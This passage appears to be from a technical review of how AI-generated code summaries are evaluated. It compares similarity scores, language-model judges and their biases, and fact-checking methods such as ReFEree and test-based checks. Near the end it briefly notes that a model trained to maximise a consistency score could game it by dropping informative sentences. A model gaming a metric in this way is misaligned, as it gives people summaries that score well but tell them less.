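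Similarity scores can be misleading when the reference is poor. In one case, the reference was a developer's comment that said only that the method was not yet documented. The generated summary described the method well, and people gave it 88 out of 100, but its similarity scores were low. In another, a poor summary got the maximum similarity score because it was identical to a poor reference. The reference helped in a third case, where SIDE gave a high score to a summary that was true but vague. The similarity scores were lower because the reference included an example that the summary lacked.

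### Ratings of newer summaries

The newest system in Roy and colleagues' study dates from 2020, and some of the systems' summaries contain a placeholder for an unknown word. The other study used a neural network that was basic even by the standards of 2022. On such data, a similarity score can correlate fairly well with human ratings partly because broken sentences score low, and today's models seldom write broken sentences.

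Robinson and Kummerfeld also used a dataset by Su and colleagues that includes summaries by large language models. Its references are better than usual, because people wrote and checked each one individually. The correlations with human ratings of informativeness were nevertheless much lower than in the older datasets:

| Score | Correlation with informativeness |
|---|---|
| METEOR | −0.09 |
| BLEU | 0.07 |
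| Sentence-BERT | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 |
| voyage-code-3 | 0.34 |
| gte-base-en | 0.35 |
| SIDE | 0.45 |

METEOR, the best of the overlap scores for comparing older systems, had no useful relationship with the ratings here. Sentence-BERT, which Haque and colleagues had recommended, did little better. The two newer embedding models lost less of their agreement with the ratings. The dataset is small, so all these figures are imprecise. The references also explain a function's role in its project more than what the function does, and Robinson and Kummerfeld think this makes the ratings quite different from the others they used. The drop may be due as much to the type of reference as to the type of summary.

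Most other tests also found that similarity scores agree only weakly with human ratings. Farjana and colleagues describe a study by Sun and colleagues in which 15 people rated summaries by large language models. Overlap scores were only weakly related to the ratings and sometimes ranked the models in the wrong order. Three studies of commit messages also found weak agreement. Dhulshette and colleagues report much better results for BERTScore than for BLEU on Java code from a telecoms company, but they compared the scores with an LLM judge's marks, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with human ratings.

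A few studies in the review are more favourable to the old scores. In one, 12 experts preferred the summaries of a new system that also had higher BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores. In another, commit messages with higher BLEU and METEOR scores also got better human ratings. The first kind of agreement is easy to get when one system is clearly better than its rivals. The new system's BLEU score was more than double the baseline's, a much larger gap than the two to five points over which Roy and colleagues found the scores so unequal.

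The thresholds from Roy's study may not apply to current models. The study made its synthetic systems by mixing summaries from five systems trained on similar short comments. Summaries from two current models can differ far more in length and style, so one model could lead by two METEOR points only because it tends to write longer answers.

In one of the commit-message studies, raters judged a language model's message the best in 78% of cases. They preferred such messages even to the developers' own, although similarity scores are highest for messages that match what the developers wrote.

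## Using a language model as the judge

A similarity score compares a summary with a reference, and many references are poor. An LLM judge can read the code instead. Robinson and Kummerfeld tested about the simplest kind of judge, which gives one overall rating, and it did as well as earlier metrics or better. One variant needs no reference, so a team could also use it to find bad docstrings in an existing project.

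According to *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of such methods, judges are particularly well suited to summaries because a summary's quality depends on human perception, which no test can measure. This also makes the judges hard to check, since the main evidence that a judge is right is its agreement with people, who often disagree with one another.

### From a prompt to a score

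*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM judge by its inputs and outputs. The judge takes one or more descriptions, the criteria for judging them, the type of judgement wanted and sometimes a reference. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice of the best description, and may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

The prompt that worked best for Crupi and colleagues is typical. The judge receives a function, a summary meant to document what the function does, and one-line definitions of three criteria: content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability. It rates the summary on each criterion from 1 ("Very poor") to 5 ("Very good") and gives a reason. Given `get_min` and the summary "Return the smallest element", a good judge might give a 3 for content adequacy and explain that the summary leaves out the case of an empty heap.

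A program then has to extract the marks from the judge's answer. In Crupi and colleagues' study, some models added summaries of their own or ignored the requested format, so the researchers checked every extracted mark by hand. They dropped three DeepSeek Coder models that returned no judgement for more than half of the summaries. Newer studies often ask for a fixed data format that a program can read directly. The final score is usually an average over many functions, and some researchers also ask the judge about each summary several times and average the answers.

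Instead of marking summaries separately, a judge can compare two and pick the better one, or rank a longer list. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. Comparison helps with judges that give nearly everything the same mark, but it can't show whether the winner is good. It also isn't clearly more reliable than marking. Petrachini and colleagues had their judge compare summaries because earlier work on chatbots had found comparisons more stable than marks. However, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found comparisons neither accurate nor consistent on programming tasks.

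### A judge that plays four roles

Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a more elaborate judge, CODERPE, in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* CODERPE prompts GPT-4 to act as a code reviewer, the code's original author, a code editor or a systems analyst. In each role, GPT-4 rates the summary's coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency with the code, one at a time, from 0 to 4. The prompt also includes four example summaries with the scores people gave them.

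Wu and colleagues tested CODERPE on the 300 summaries of Java methods that Shi, Wang and colleagues had used to compare variants of BLEU. Fifteen students with programming experience rated the same summaries. The table shows correlations with the students' average ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

| Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| CODERPE as code reviewer, with a reference | 0.82 | 0.58 |
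| CODERPE as code reviewer, without a reference | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| BLEU-DC | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| METEOR | 0.60 | 0.44 |

CODERPE did better than every similarity score, and it hardly needed the reference. Its lead over BERTScore is large by Spearman's coefficient but fairly small by Kendall's.

The roles seem to matter little. Without a reference, all four had average Spearman correlations between 0.80 and 0.82. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt on an older model. Having the model follow written evaluation steps lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, and asking it to justify each mark afterwards lowered it to 0.68. Asking three times and averaging the marks raised the correlation to 0.78.

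The 300 summaries came from five older systems, and some are barely English. One begins "unmarks notification session ( a name a for a". A judge can tell such text from a readable sentence without understanding the code, so a correlation of 0.82 on this data is weak evidence of how well CODERPE would tell apart two fluent summaries by current models.

### Do judges agree with developers?

Crupi and colleagues tested judges on more modern summaries. They took 99 Java and 99 Python functions, choosing the longest in a benchmark because a good summary probably matters most for those. Each function had a summary by its developer and one by each of five models, apart from a few that came out empty, which left 1,163 summaries. The same five models then acted as judges. The researchers compared each judge's marks with the median of three human ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha. These are the results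 for Java:

| Judge | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency and understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama 13B | −0.02 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

For Python, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people was 0.63 on content adequacy, 0.36 on conciseness and 0.44 on fluency and understandability. It was the only judge whose marks for adequacy were of much use. The CodeLlama models showed almost no agreement with people, and some of their values were far below zero, which means worse than chance. Of the 594 Java summaries, 354 had a median human mark of 5 for conciseness but got a 3 from CodeLlama 7B.

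Detailed guidelines that help human raters agree with one another don't necessarily bring a model's ratings closer to theirs. When GPT-4-turbo was given the guidelines that the human raters had used, its agreement with them on content adequacy fell to 0.52 for Java and 0.55 for Python, and its agreement on conciseness in Python fell from 0.36 to 0.03.

The average marks for content adequacy in Java show how the judges differ:

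| Author of the summaries | Human raters | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 | 4.84 | 4.00 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 | 4.72 | 4.01 |
| Developers | 2.97 | 3.26 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 | 4.46 | 4.02 |

CodeLlama 7B gave almost everything a 4. GPT-4-turbo was a little generous but ranked the summary writers in the same order as people did, except for the bottom two. Both people and GPT-4-turbo rated the developers' own comments far below GPT-4-turbo's summaries. GPT-4-turbo would have been a good enough judge for someone who only wants to know which model writes the best summaries.

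In the same study, GPT-4-turbo was much worse at judging programs, accepting half of the incorrect Java functions as correct. Crupi and colleagues think it did better on summaries because its training data contained so much ordinary text. A judge may also be able to estimate how much of a function a summary covers without working out exactly what the function does. If so, it could agree closely with human raters on content adequacy and still miss a single false word, such as "largest" for "smallest".

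Wang and colleagues got a less favourable result for language-model judges. They sampled 50 functions from CodeXGLUE, collected three model-written summaries of each and scored all 150 summaries by hand. He, Shi and colleagues report that older scores such as ROUGE and METEOR agreed with the human scores significantly better than the judges did. For code translated between programming languages, however, the best judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for a version of chrF.

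He, Shi and colleagues attribute the conflict between their findings and those of Wu and colleagues to differences in data, prompts and models. The broken sentences in Wu's data may have made the judge's task easier, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-turbo also did fairly well on the modern summaries that Crupi and colleagues collected. Crupi and colleagues didn't compare their judges with similarity scores, so their study can't show which method is better.

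### Newer judges on the same summaries

The judges in these studies are old. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same 1,163 summaries, along with SE-Jury and CodeVisionary, two methods that combine several model agents. It also used two other datasets, one on commit messages and one on code readability. None of the five was consistently better across the three datasets than the judges in the original studies.

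This is surprising, given how much better models have become at programming. One explanation is that the test can't measure the improvement. If a newer judge detects an error that all three raters missed and gives a lower score as a result, its agreement with them falls. Raters also differ in how much they care about brevity or technical terms, and a better understanding of code doesn't help a judge predict those preferences.

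Researchers often compare how closely a judge matches the median human rating with how closely the raters match one another. This favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's ratings. He, Shan and colleagues therefore measured how well each human rater matched the median of the others. By this standard, GPT-4-turbo did significantly worse than a human rater on all three qualities in both programming languages.

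GPT-4-turbo sometimes seemed better than a human rater on summaries that people disagreed about. This is misleading because selecting summaries on which the raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look unreliable, while the judge's marks play no part in the selection. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that person appeared to have the same advantage on content adequacy.

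### Known faults and their remedies

A judge that compares summaries may be influenced by their order. Wang and colleagues found that even large models often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. If a judge always picks the first summary and system A's summaries always come first, A wins every comparison. If the order is random, A wins about half, so the bias no longer favours either system, but the individual verdicts are still worthless. If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders and counts only the verdicts that stay the same, neither system wins any comparison and the bias becomes obvious. This requires twice as many judgments. Crupi and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the judge one summary at a time.

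Length is harder to deal with, because a longer summary may be more informative. Wu and colleagues describe one case where CODERPE may have penalised a summary for lacking detail. ChatGPT had summarised a method as attempting to delete a file and its associated resources and returning whether this succeeded. People thought the summary concise and effective, but CODERPE gave it only 2 out of 4. The judge used by Petrachini and colleagues showed no such tendency in its explanations, of which 97% mentioned accuracy or correctness and fewer than 2% praised detail. But the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its choice.

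Judging conciseness separately at least makes the trade-off visible. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation*, Nazar and Treude (2026) had Llama 3 rank three summaries of each of 150 Java files. A language model wrote one of the summaries, and rule-based programs wrote the other two. The language model's summary ranked first for accuracy in 145 of 149 valid rankings, but first for conciseness in only 67. A stricter remedy is to ask every system for summaries of the same length.

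Judges are also sensitive to features of code that don't affect what it does. *CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests 26 judges on generated programs, repaired programs and unit tests. All 26 judges were significantly unstable when the researchers changed the order of the answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments. The benchmark doesn't cover summaries, but a judge of summaries has to read code too. In one experiment, Crupi and colleagues took programs that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and made small changes that didn't affect their behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones.

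Names can also make a judge too lenient. One of the methods in Wu's data, `poln`, converts an object to text, passes it to `po` and then calls `pln`. ChatGPT's summary said that the method prints the text followed by a newline. CODERPE gave the summary full marks for consistency, although `po` and `pln` are defined elsewhere and the summary couldn't be verified from the code shown. The judge presumably inferred what they do from their names, as ChatGPT had.

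As a precaution, researchers can remove the comments from the code, replace its names with neutral ones and see whether the marks change. For `poln`, showing the judge the two missing methods would also help. Researchers can also have the judge check each sentence of a summary against the code separately, so that its general impression affects the marks less.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

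Many researchers suspect that a model favours text it wrote. Zheng and colleagues, in their work on chatbots, listed this among the main weaknesses of LLM judges. Crupi and colleagues tested for this bias by subtracting the median human mark from the judge's mark. For content adequacy in Java, GPT-4-turbo overrated its own summaries by an average of 0.13 points, the developers' comments by 0.29 and CodeLlama 7B's summaries by 0.63. Crupi and colleagues concluded that the model did not favour its own summaries.

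However, the test had little chance of finding that GPT-4-turbo was biased toward its own summaries. People had given those summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so a judge could have overrated them by at most 0.32 on average. CodeLlama 7B's summaries averaged 2.88, which left far more room for overrating. Crupi and colleagues also checked the judges' ratings of programs against unit tests. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own programs slightly more than other models' programs, but the effect was negligible.

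Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, provide a comparison with more room at the top of the scale. GPT-5-mini wrote documentation as part of their system, CodeDoc, and also judged it against documentation from another system, RepoAgent. Three graduate students and a model from a different company rated the same 45 pairs:

| Judge | RepoAgent | CodeDoc | Difference |
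|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 3.09 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.24 | 3.79 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.11 | 3.63 | 0.52 |

GPT-5-mini's scores were slightly generous to both systems, and its preference for CodeDoc was almost the same as the students'. If the model is biased towards its own writing, the effect here is small. This result differs from the work on chatbots, perhaps because a summary has to match a piece of code and so leaves less room for a personal style than a chatbot's answer does.

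The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the one being evaluated, as Petrachini and colleagues did, and Nazar and Treude. But models from different companies might share a bias toward machine-written text in general, which this precaution wouldn't remove. For that reason, Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend reporting an embedding-based score alongside the judge's.

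### Rankings and rubrics in recent work

Petrachini and colleagues combined several of these precautions when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank each docstring against two summaries by another model. They gave the judge the surrounding code, labeled the three descriptions A, B and C in random order, and didn't allow ties. Against Gemini 3 Flash's summaries, the docstring came first in 8.1% of the rankings when Gemini was given the rest of the class and 9.6% when it was given the whole file.

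These figures count a docstring as winning only if it came first, so they differ from the results of comparing two descriptions at a time. A docstring that came second counts as a loss even though it beat one of the generated summaries. This happened with `apparent_encoding`, where the judge preferred the short docstring to a summary full of unsupported advice. A docstring that came second every time would win half of its individual comparisons but have a win rate of zero.

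Han and colleagues instead give the judge a long list of criteria. They used GPT-5-mini to extract candidate criteria from international standards for software documentation and from GitHub's style guide, then removed duplicates and unclear wording by hand. This produced two rubrics, one with 14 criteria and one with 12, with each criterion marked from 1 to 5. The rubrics cover matters that a short prompt would miss, such as maintainability and whether a reader can navigate the text.

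To test the rubrics, the researchers hid 20%, 40% or 60% of the text in official documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Scores fell steadily as they hid more text. Any rubric should at least pass this test, which covers only missing text. Replacing true statements with false ones would be a harder test, especially because they had told the judge to focus only on the documentation and the criterion at hand. A judge needs to check the code carefully to notice that "largest" should be "smallest".

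The evaluation is also circular, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge marks CodeDoc's output by the same rubric that CodeDoc received in its writing instructions. They reply that any inflation affects every system equally, since all are marked by that rubric. This isn't convincing, because one of the two baselines wrote without seeing the criteria. The students' preference for CodeDoc is better evidence, although they too used criteria from the rubric. A fairer test would ask developers which documentation they prefer, without giving them the criteria.

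Evaluations of summaries of large codebases now often report judges' scores alongside human ratings. *Agent4cs* (2026), which presents a group of cooperating models that summarise such codebases, reports a positive correlation between human scores and those from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Zhu and colleagues, whose RepoSummary describes whole repositories, used two judges and a third to break ties, according to Farjana and colleagues. The correlation with human ratings was moderate to strong.

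### Agreement between models as a sign of confidence

Some old programs have no documentation, and few people still understand them. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) try to determine which summaries of COBOL code, still common in banking and insurance, are safe to use and which need an expert's review. They have three different models summarise the same code and treat agreement between them as a sign that the summary is right.

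A judge compares the main summary with each of the other two. It labels each comparison "agree", "mostly agree" or "disagree" and scores it from 0 to 10. The confidence is the average of the two scores, counting any disagreement as 0, minus a penalty if both comparisons end in disagreement. For example, one agreement with a score of 10 and one disagreement give a confidence of 5.

The penalty has no effect because it applies only when both contributions are already 0, and the formula doesn't allow negative confidence. Two hesitant disagreements and two emphatic ones both end at 0, though the researchers meant the penalty to separate emphatic disagreement from contested cases.

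The experiment they report doesn't test agreement between models at all. It uses summaries from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combines two other signals. One is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own words. The other is a judge's estimate of how much of the code the summary covers. Experts compared the summaries with references they had written themselves:

| Confidence, out of 10 | Summaries | Acceptable to experts |
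|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17 | 16 |
| 4 to 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Below 4 | 3 | 0 |

This looks promising for deciding what to review first. But the table covers only 30 pieces of code, although the paper describes a test set of 100. In the top group, 16 of 17 summaries were acceptable, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 71%, which is too low for anyone who plans to use the summaries without review.

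Checking whether models agree also can't reveal an error that they all share, which Colombo and colleagues note as a limit of their method. More data wouldn't remove this limit. For example, three models that see only `get_min` will probably all infer from its name that it returns the smallest element. If the rest of the class keeps the largest element in front, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

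### Results without human ratings

Some studies rely on a judge without checking its judgments against people's. Farjana and colleagues list one that used a judge to rate helpfulness and completeness without this comparison. Nazar and Treude evaluated their summaries with similarity scores and Llama 3's rankings. To check the judge's consistency, they correlated its rankings on each criterion with its overall rankings, and found a correlation of 0.91 for accuracy. But the overall rankings combine the rankings on the separate criteria, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. It shows that the judge ranked summaries similarly on most criteria, and it would be just as high if the judge were consistently wrong.

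Their main result is still believable because the difference is so large. One of the rule-based summaries describes a class as providing "methods to create, create, check for managing factory", and few readers would prefer that to a normal sentence. The risk is greater when a judge finds a small difference between two fluent summaries.

How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose system A's summaries are better than system B's for 80% of functions, and a judge picks the better summary 70% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the comparisons. This understates A's lead but identifies the right winner, and with enough functions the result will be clear. Now suppose the two systems are equally good, but A writes longer summaries and the judge picks the longer one 62% of the time. A again wins 62% of the comparisons, and testing more functions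 would make that figure more precise without correcting the bias. The judge's output would not show which of the two situations had occurred.

Checking a language model judge against human ratings takes more than a handful of them. Two of the researchers in Petrachini's team ranked the descriptions of 20 functions themselves, and the judge agreed with each of them in 65% to 70% of cases on which of the two generated summaries was better. With only 20 cases, 70% agreement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so it doesn't rule out a judge that chooses between them at random. The judge's preference for Gemini's summaries over docstrings is far too strong to be random, but two people's rankings for 20 functions can't show whether developers share it, especially as their full rankings of the three descriptions agreed so little.

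## Checking a summary directly against the code

An LLM judge that gives a whole summary one score can overlook a single false word, and a reader can't tell from the score which sentence is wrong. Other methods also work without a reference summary but compare the summary with the code more closely. SIDE also gives the whole summary one score, but it uses a small network trained to recognise whether a comment belongs to a piece of code. Later methods check the names in a summary, check each of its sentences, or run tests written from it.

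### SIDE

Mastropaolo, Di Penta and colleagues built SIDE by contrastive learning, in which a network learns from examples of what belongs together and what doesn't. Each training example has three parts: a Java method, the developer's comment on it, and a comment that doesn't fit. The network turns each part into a vector. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the triplet loss, which in its usual form is

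loss = max(0, d(code, right comment) − d(code, wrong comment) + margin)

where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the wrong comment is farther from the code than the right one by at least the margin. The score of a new summary is the cosine similarity between its vector and the code's, so SIDE runs from −1 to 1.

The 164,923 training methods came from the Java part of CodeXGLUE. The researchers chose most of the wrong comments at random from other methods. Such comments are easy to reject, because a comment about parsing dates has little in common with a method that deletes a file. The researchers therefore added 61,001 harder examples, in which the wrong comment came from inside the method itself and described less than a quarter of its statements. The harder examples made almost no difference to the results, perhaps because only 15% of the methods had a suitable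 comment inside them.

Neither kind of example teaches the network to reject a comment that differs from the correct one by a single false word. For `get_min`, a typical wrong comment in training would be "Deletes the temporary file" rather than "Return the largest element", so there is little reason to expect SIDE to distinguish "smallest" from "largest".

SIDE adds information that similarity scores lack. Mastropaolo and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main independent ways in which a set of scores varies, on the ten scores they had used to predict human ratings. The first component accounted for 55% of the variation and came mostly from similarity to the reference. The second accounted for 16%, and SIDE contributed most to it. This alone doesn't show that the information SIDE adds is useful, but SIDE also had the strongest relationship of the ten with developers'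 ratings of content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.

All those summaries described Java methods. Afrin and colleagues warn that SIDE needs retraining to work on other programming languages, though some researchers have used it on Python without retraining. They report that a version retrained on Python correlates better with human ratings of adequacy than the original does. The retrained version also gave a higher average score on the Python summaries that Crupi and colleagues collected, 0.90 compared with 0.65, but this is weaker evidence because a metric that gave every summary 0.90 would have the same average.

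### Why one score misses false statements

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) counted a comment as inaccurate if anything in it was false, which is a stricter standard than a rating from 1 to 5. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments on 180 Java methods were inaccurate, as were about a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model.

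They then tried nine existing checks on 141 of GPT-3's comments. The checks included BLEU, Sentence-BERT, tools designed to find comments that don't match their code, and a prompt asking GPT-3 whether the two were consistent. None gave significantly different results for accurate and inaccurate comments. With only 141 comments, they could have missed a weak relationship between a check's results and accuracy, but it wouldn't be much help in deciding which comments to keep.

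Models may find a narrower question easier to answer. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, tested this on changes to Python libraries. When asked whether a change preserved the program's behaviour, five models flagged most changes as altering it, and only 29% to 33% of those flags were correct. Flagging changes at random would have been correct 25% of the time. When the same models were asked whether one specific claim about the code still held after the change, the share of correct flags rose to between 71% and 97%. The claims were test assertions, which are more precise than most sentences in a summary, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary descriptions.

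### Checking the names in a summary

Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, divide a summary by the code elements it mentions, such as variables, methods and classes, which they call entities. Their method has two stages:

1. A parser lists the entities in the code, and a language model lists those in the summary. A program matches the two lists by spelling. If a name in the summary has no match in the code, the sentences containing it count as unsupported.
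2. For each name that does match, the program collects the sentences that mention it, and a language model decides whether they describe it correctly.

One of their examples shows why both stages are necessary. A Java method called `getJobID` takes a job's name and just returns −1. A model's summary said that the method connects to a database, looks up the job and stores its status in a variable called `jobStatus`. The first stage can detect the invented variable, but only the second can detect that the summary misdescribes what happens to the job's ID, because a summary of this method could legitimately mention the ID.

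CodeSumEval, a dataset built to test the method, contains 411 summaries that seven models wrote for Java methods. Eight Java experts judged 9,933 pairings of an entity with the sentences about it. Only 3% of these descriptions were wrong, but 32% of the summaries contained at least one error. Checking a summary took 30 minutes or more in the first round because annotators often had to look up documentation. The errors all arose naturally, although the prompt may have encouraged some by asking for each method's "business purpose", which a single method seldom reveals.

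About half of the errors came from complicated code, such as nested conditions. Another 13% came from relying on a name, such as `getJobID`, instead of the code. Annotators found it hard to judge descriptions of functions defined elsewhere.

With GPT-4o, the two-stage method reached an F1 score of 0.73 at deciding which summaries contained an error. F1 combines precision and recall, and the score here is the average of the F1 for faulty summaries and the F1 for sound ones. When GPT-4o was given the code and the whole summary and asked to list the errors, it scored 0.28, which is lower than the 0.41 or so that a program would score on this mix by approving every summary. With this direct prompt, GPT-4o seems to have found fault with nearly every summary, sometimes citing names that weren't in the summary.

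The method has trouble with rephrased names. A summary may use "prepared statement" where the code contains `PreparedStatement`, and the spellings don't match. The method also doesn't check sentences that mention no code element, such as "Return the largest element", so it could miss the error in `get_min`.

### Checking each sentence

ReFEree, the method that Bae and colleagues developed, checks every sentence, whether or not it names anything. It also gives the model definitions from outside the function. The steps are:

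1. Build a map of the project that links each function, class and variable to the ones it depends on.
2. Look up the definitions of whatever the function uses directly, and add them to the code. For outside libraries, add the official documentation instead.
3. Split the summary into sentences.
4. For each sentence, ask a language model four separate questions: does it contain a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong account of what the code does, or irrelevant context? Record 0 if the model finds that kind of error and 1 if it doesn't.
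5. Average all the answers.

As a formula, for a summary with n sentences,

score = (1/4n) × Σ f(S, C)

where f(S, C) is the answer for sentence S and error type C, and the sum runs over all sentences and all four types. A score of 1 means that the model found no errors.

Take a made-up summary of `get_min`: "Returns the largest element, or None if the heap is empty. The scheduler uses it to pick the next job." Suppose the class keeps its smallest element in front and the model answers as follows:

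| Sentence | Name | Type | Functionality | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns the largest element, or None if the heap is empty." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The scheduler uses it to pick the next job." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the eight answers are 1, so the score is 0.75. That seems generous for a summary with an error in each sentence. Adding two true sentences would raise it to 14/16, or 0.88, without fixing the errors. The individual answers are more useful than the average for correcting the summary, because they show which sentence to change and why.

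Bae and colleagues tested ReFEree on summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions, each with a human-approved score from 1 to 5 for factual consistency. The table shows the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with those scores. G-Eval is an LLM judge that follows written steps to score the whole summary. FActScore splits a text into individual facts and checks whether each one is true.

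| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| SIDE | −0.054 | 0.025 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.044 | 0.256 |
| FActScore | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| CODERPE | 0.392 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with dependency information | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without dependency information | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

SIDE and BLEU were useless here. SIDE was trained for Java, so its poor result on Python is no surprise, but it did almost as badly on Java. Its training comments were single sentences, whereas these summaries have several, most of them plausible and on topic. A measure of how well a summary fits the code overall won't detect a single unsuitable sentence.

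Bae and colleagues describe ReFEree as 15% to 18% better than G-Eval, but only ReFEree was given extra definitions in that comparison. When both had them, the lead shrank to about 10% for Python and 4% for Java. Splitting the summary contributed little by itself, at least for Python, where ReFEree without the extra definitions barely beat G-Eval. FActScore, which also splits the summary, did no better than the judges that score it as a whole. ReFEree seems to work because it combines single sentences, specific questions and the right definitions.

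Adding still more context, in the form of the definitions that those definitions depend on, lowered the Python correlation from 0.459 to 0.448. The model also made more mistakes on functions with many dependencies. It misjudged 10.6% of the sentences about functionality for functions with more than ten dependencies, compared with 2.6% for functions with none.

The sentence-by-sentence check takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.004 per summary, roughly nine times as long as G-Eval and 20 times the price. That is affordable for a benchmark but perhaps too slow for a tool that checks a docstring while a programmer types.

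### Planted errors and suggested labels

These results come from summaries that Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT write. They told it to include at least one false sentence in each and gave it examples of the four kinds of error that ReFEree looks for, because ordinary summaries contained too few errors of some kinds to test each question properly. But the test favours a method whose questions match the planted errors, and a new model may make errors that fit none of the four kinds. The natural errors in CodeSumEval would make a good second test.

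A smaller experiment used 183 docstrings by real developers. People rated these 4.94 out of 5 on average. ReFEree gave them 0.94 out of 1, while G-Eval gave them only 3.04 out of 5. ReFEree evidently raises few false alarms on good documentation, but these docstrings had too few errors to measure how many natural errors it would catch.

The human marks also began as a model's suggestions. Three copies of ChatGPT, each in a different role, proposed a mark by majority vote, and three people then accepted or changed it. People tend to leave a reasonable suggestion alone, which could favour any method based on a similar model. To check, the researchers compared these marks with others that people had given without suggestions. The two sets matched in 89.5% of cases and never differed by more than one point, so the bias in the summary marks is probably small.

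The sentence labels deserve more caution. ReFEree agreed with them 93% of the time, but ChatGPT had proposed those labels in response to nearly the same questions that ReFEree uses. The annotators' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for sentences) may also be higher than it would have been without ChatGPT's suggestions.

The search for definitions follows what a function uses, so for `get_min` it would probably find only the line that creates `self.heap` as an empty list. It would miss the methods that add and remove items, because `get_min` doesn't call them, and the model would have to guess the order of the items from the function's name.

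### Running tests written from the description

Running the code avoids this guess. Kang and colleagues propose document testing, in which a language model turns a comment into unit tests. The model receives the comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs), but not its body, so that the tests depend on what the comment says. It first rewrites the comment as pairs of conditions and results, such as "when the heap is empty, then the method returns None". It then writes three tests for each pair, and a program runs them on the real code.

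Given the wrong summary of `get_min`, a model might write a test that adds 3, 1 and 2 to a heap and checks that the method returns 3. If the class keeps the smallest element in front, the method returns 1 and the test fails. Because the test adds items with the class's own method, it shows which element the class keeps in front, which nobody could tell by reading `get_min` alone.

A failed test doesn't prove that the comment is false, because the model may have written a bad test. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the results into a score:

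score = passed tests − w × failed tests

They derived this from Bayes' rule, assuming only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones. It worked best when w was above 10, so that one failure outweighed ten passes. A high weight makes sense because a comment with one false statement counts as inaccurate even if its other nine statements are true.

On GPT-3's comments, the score ranked a random accurate comment above a random inaccurate one about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At one possible cut-off, it would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and 28% of the accurate ones, which is too many mistakes for automatic filtering. The figures also leave out errors about a method's intended use, which no test of its behaviour can reveal. A failed test is still useful to a person, who can see exactly which claim it contradicts. For example,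 one comment said that a method returns null for an unknown column, but the test showed that it stops with an error.

### True sentences that leave out what matters

A summary that leaves out important behaviour can still pass any method that only looks for false statements. "Return the smallest element" would get a perfect score of 1 from ReFEree, though it doesn't mention the empty heap. A programmer who relied on it might add 1 to the result, and with an empty heap the program would crash, because Python can't add 1 to `None`. Document testing also misses such omissions, since a model writes no tests for behaviour that the comment doesn't mention.

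Bae and colleagues left out completeness, reasoning that a false summary misleads developers however complete it is. That is a fair reason to measure consistency and completeness separately, but not to measure only one. A model trained to maximise a consistency score could improve most easily by dropping any sentence that might be wrong, including the most informative ones. The feature coverage used for RepoSummary has the opposite weakness, since false statements don't lower it. Reporting both kinds of measure would make it harder to raise one at the expense of the other.

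### What coding agents write about their own changes

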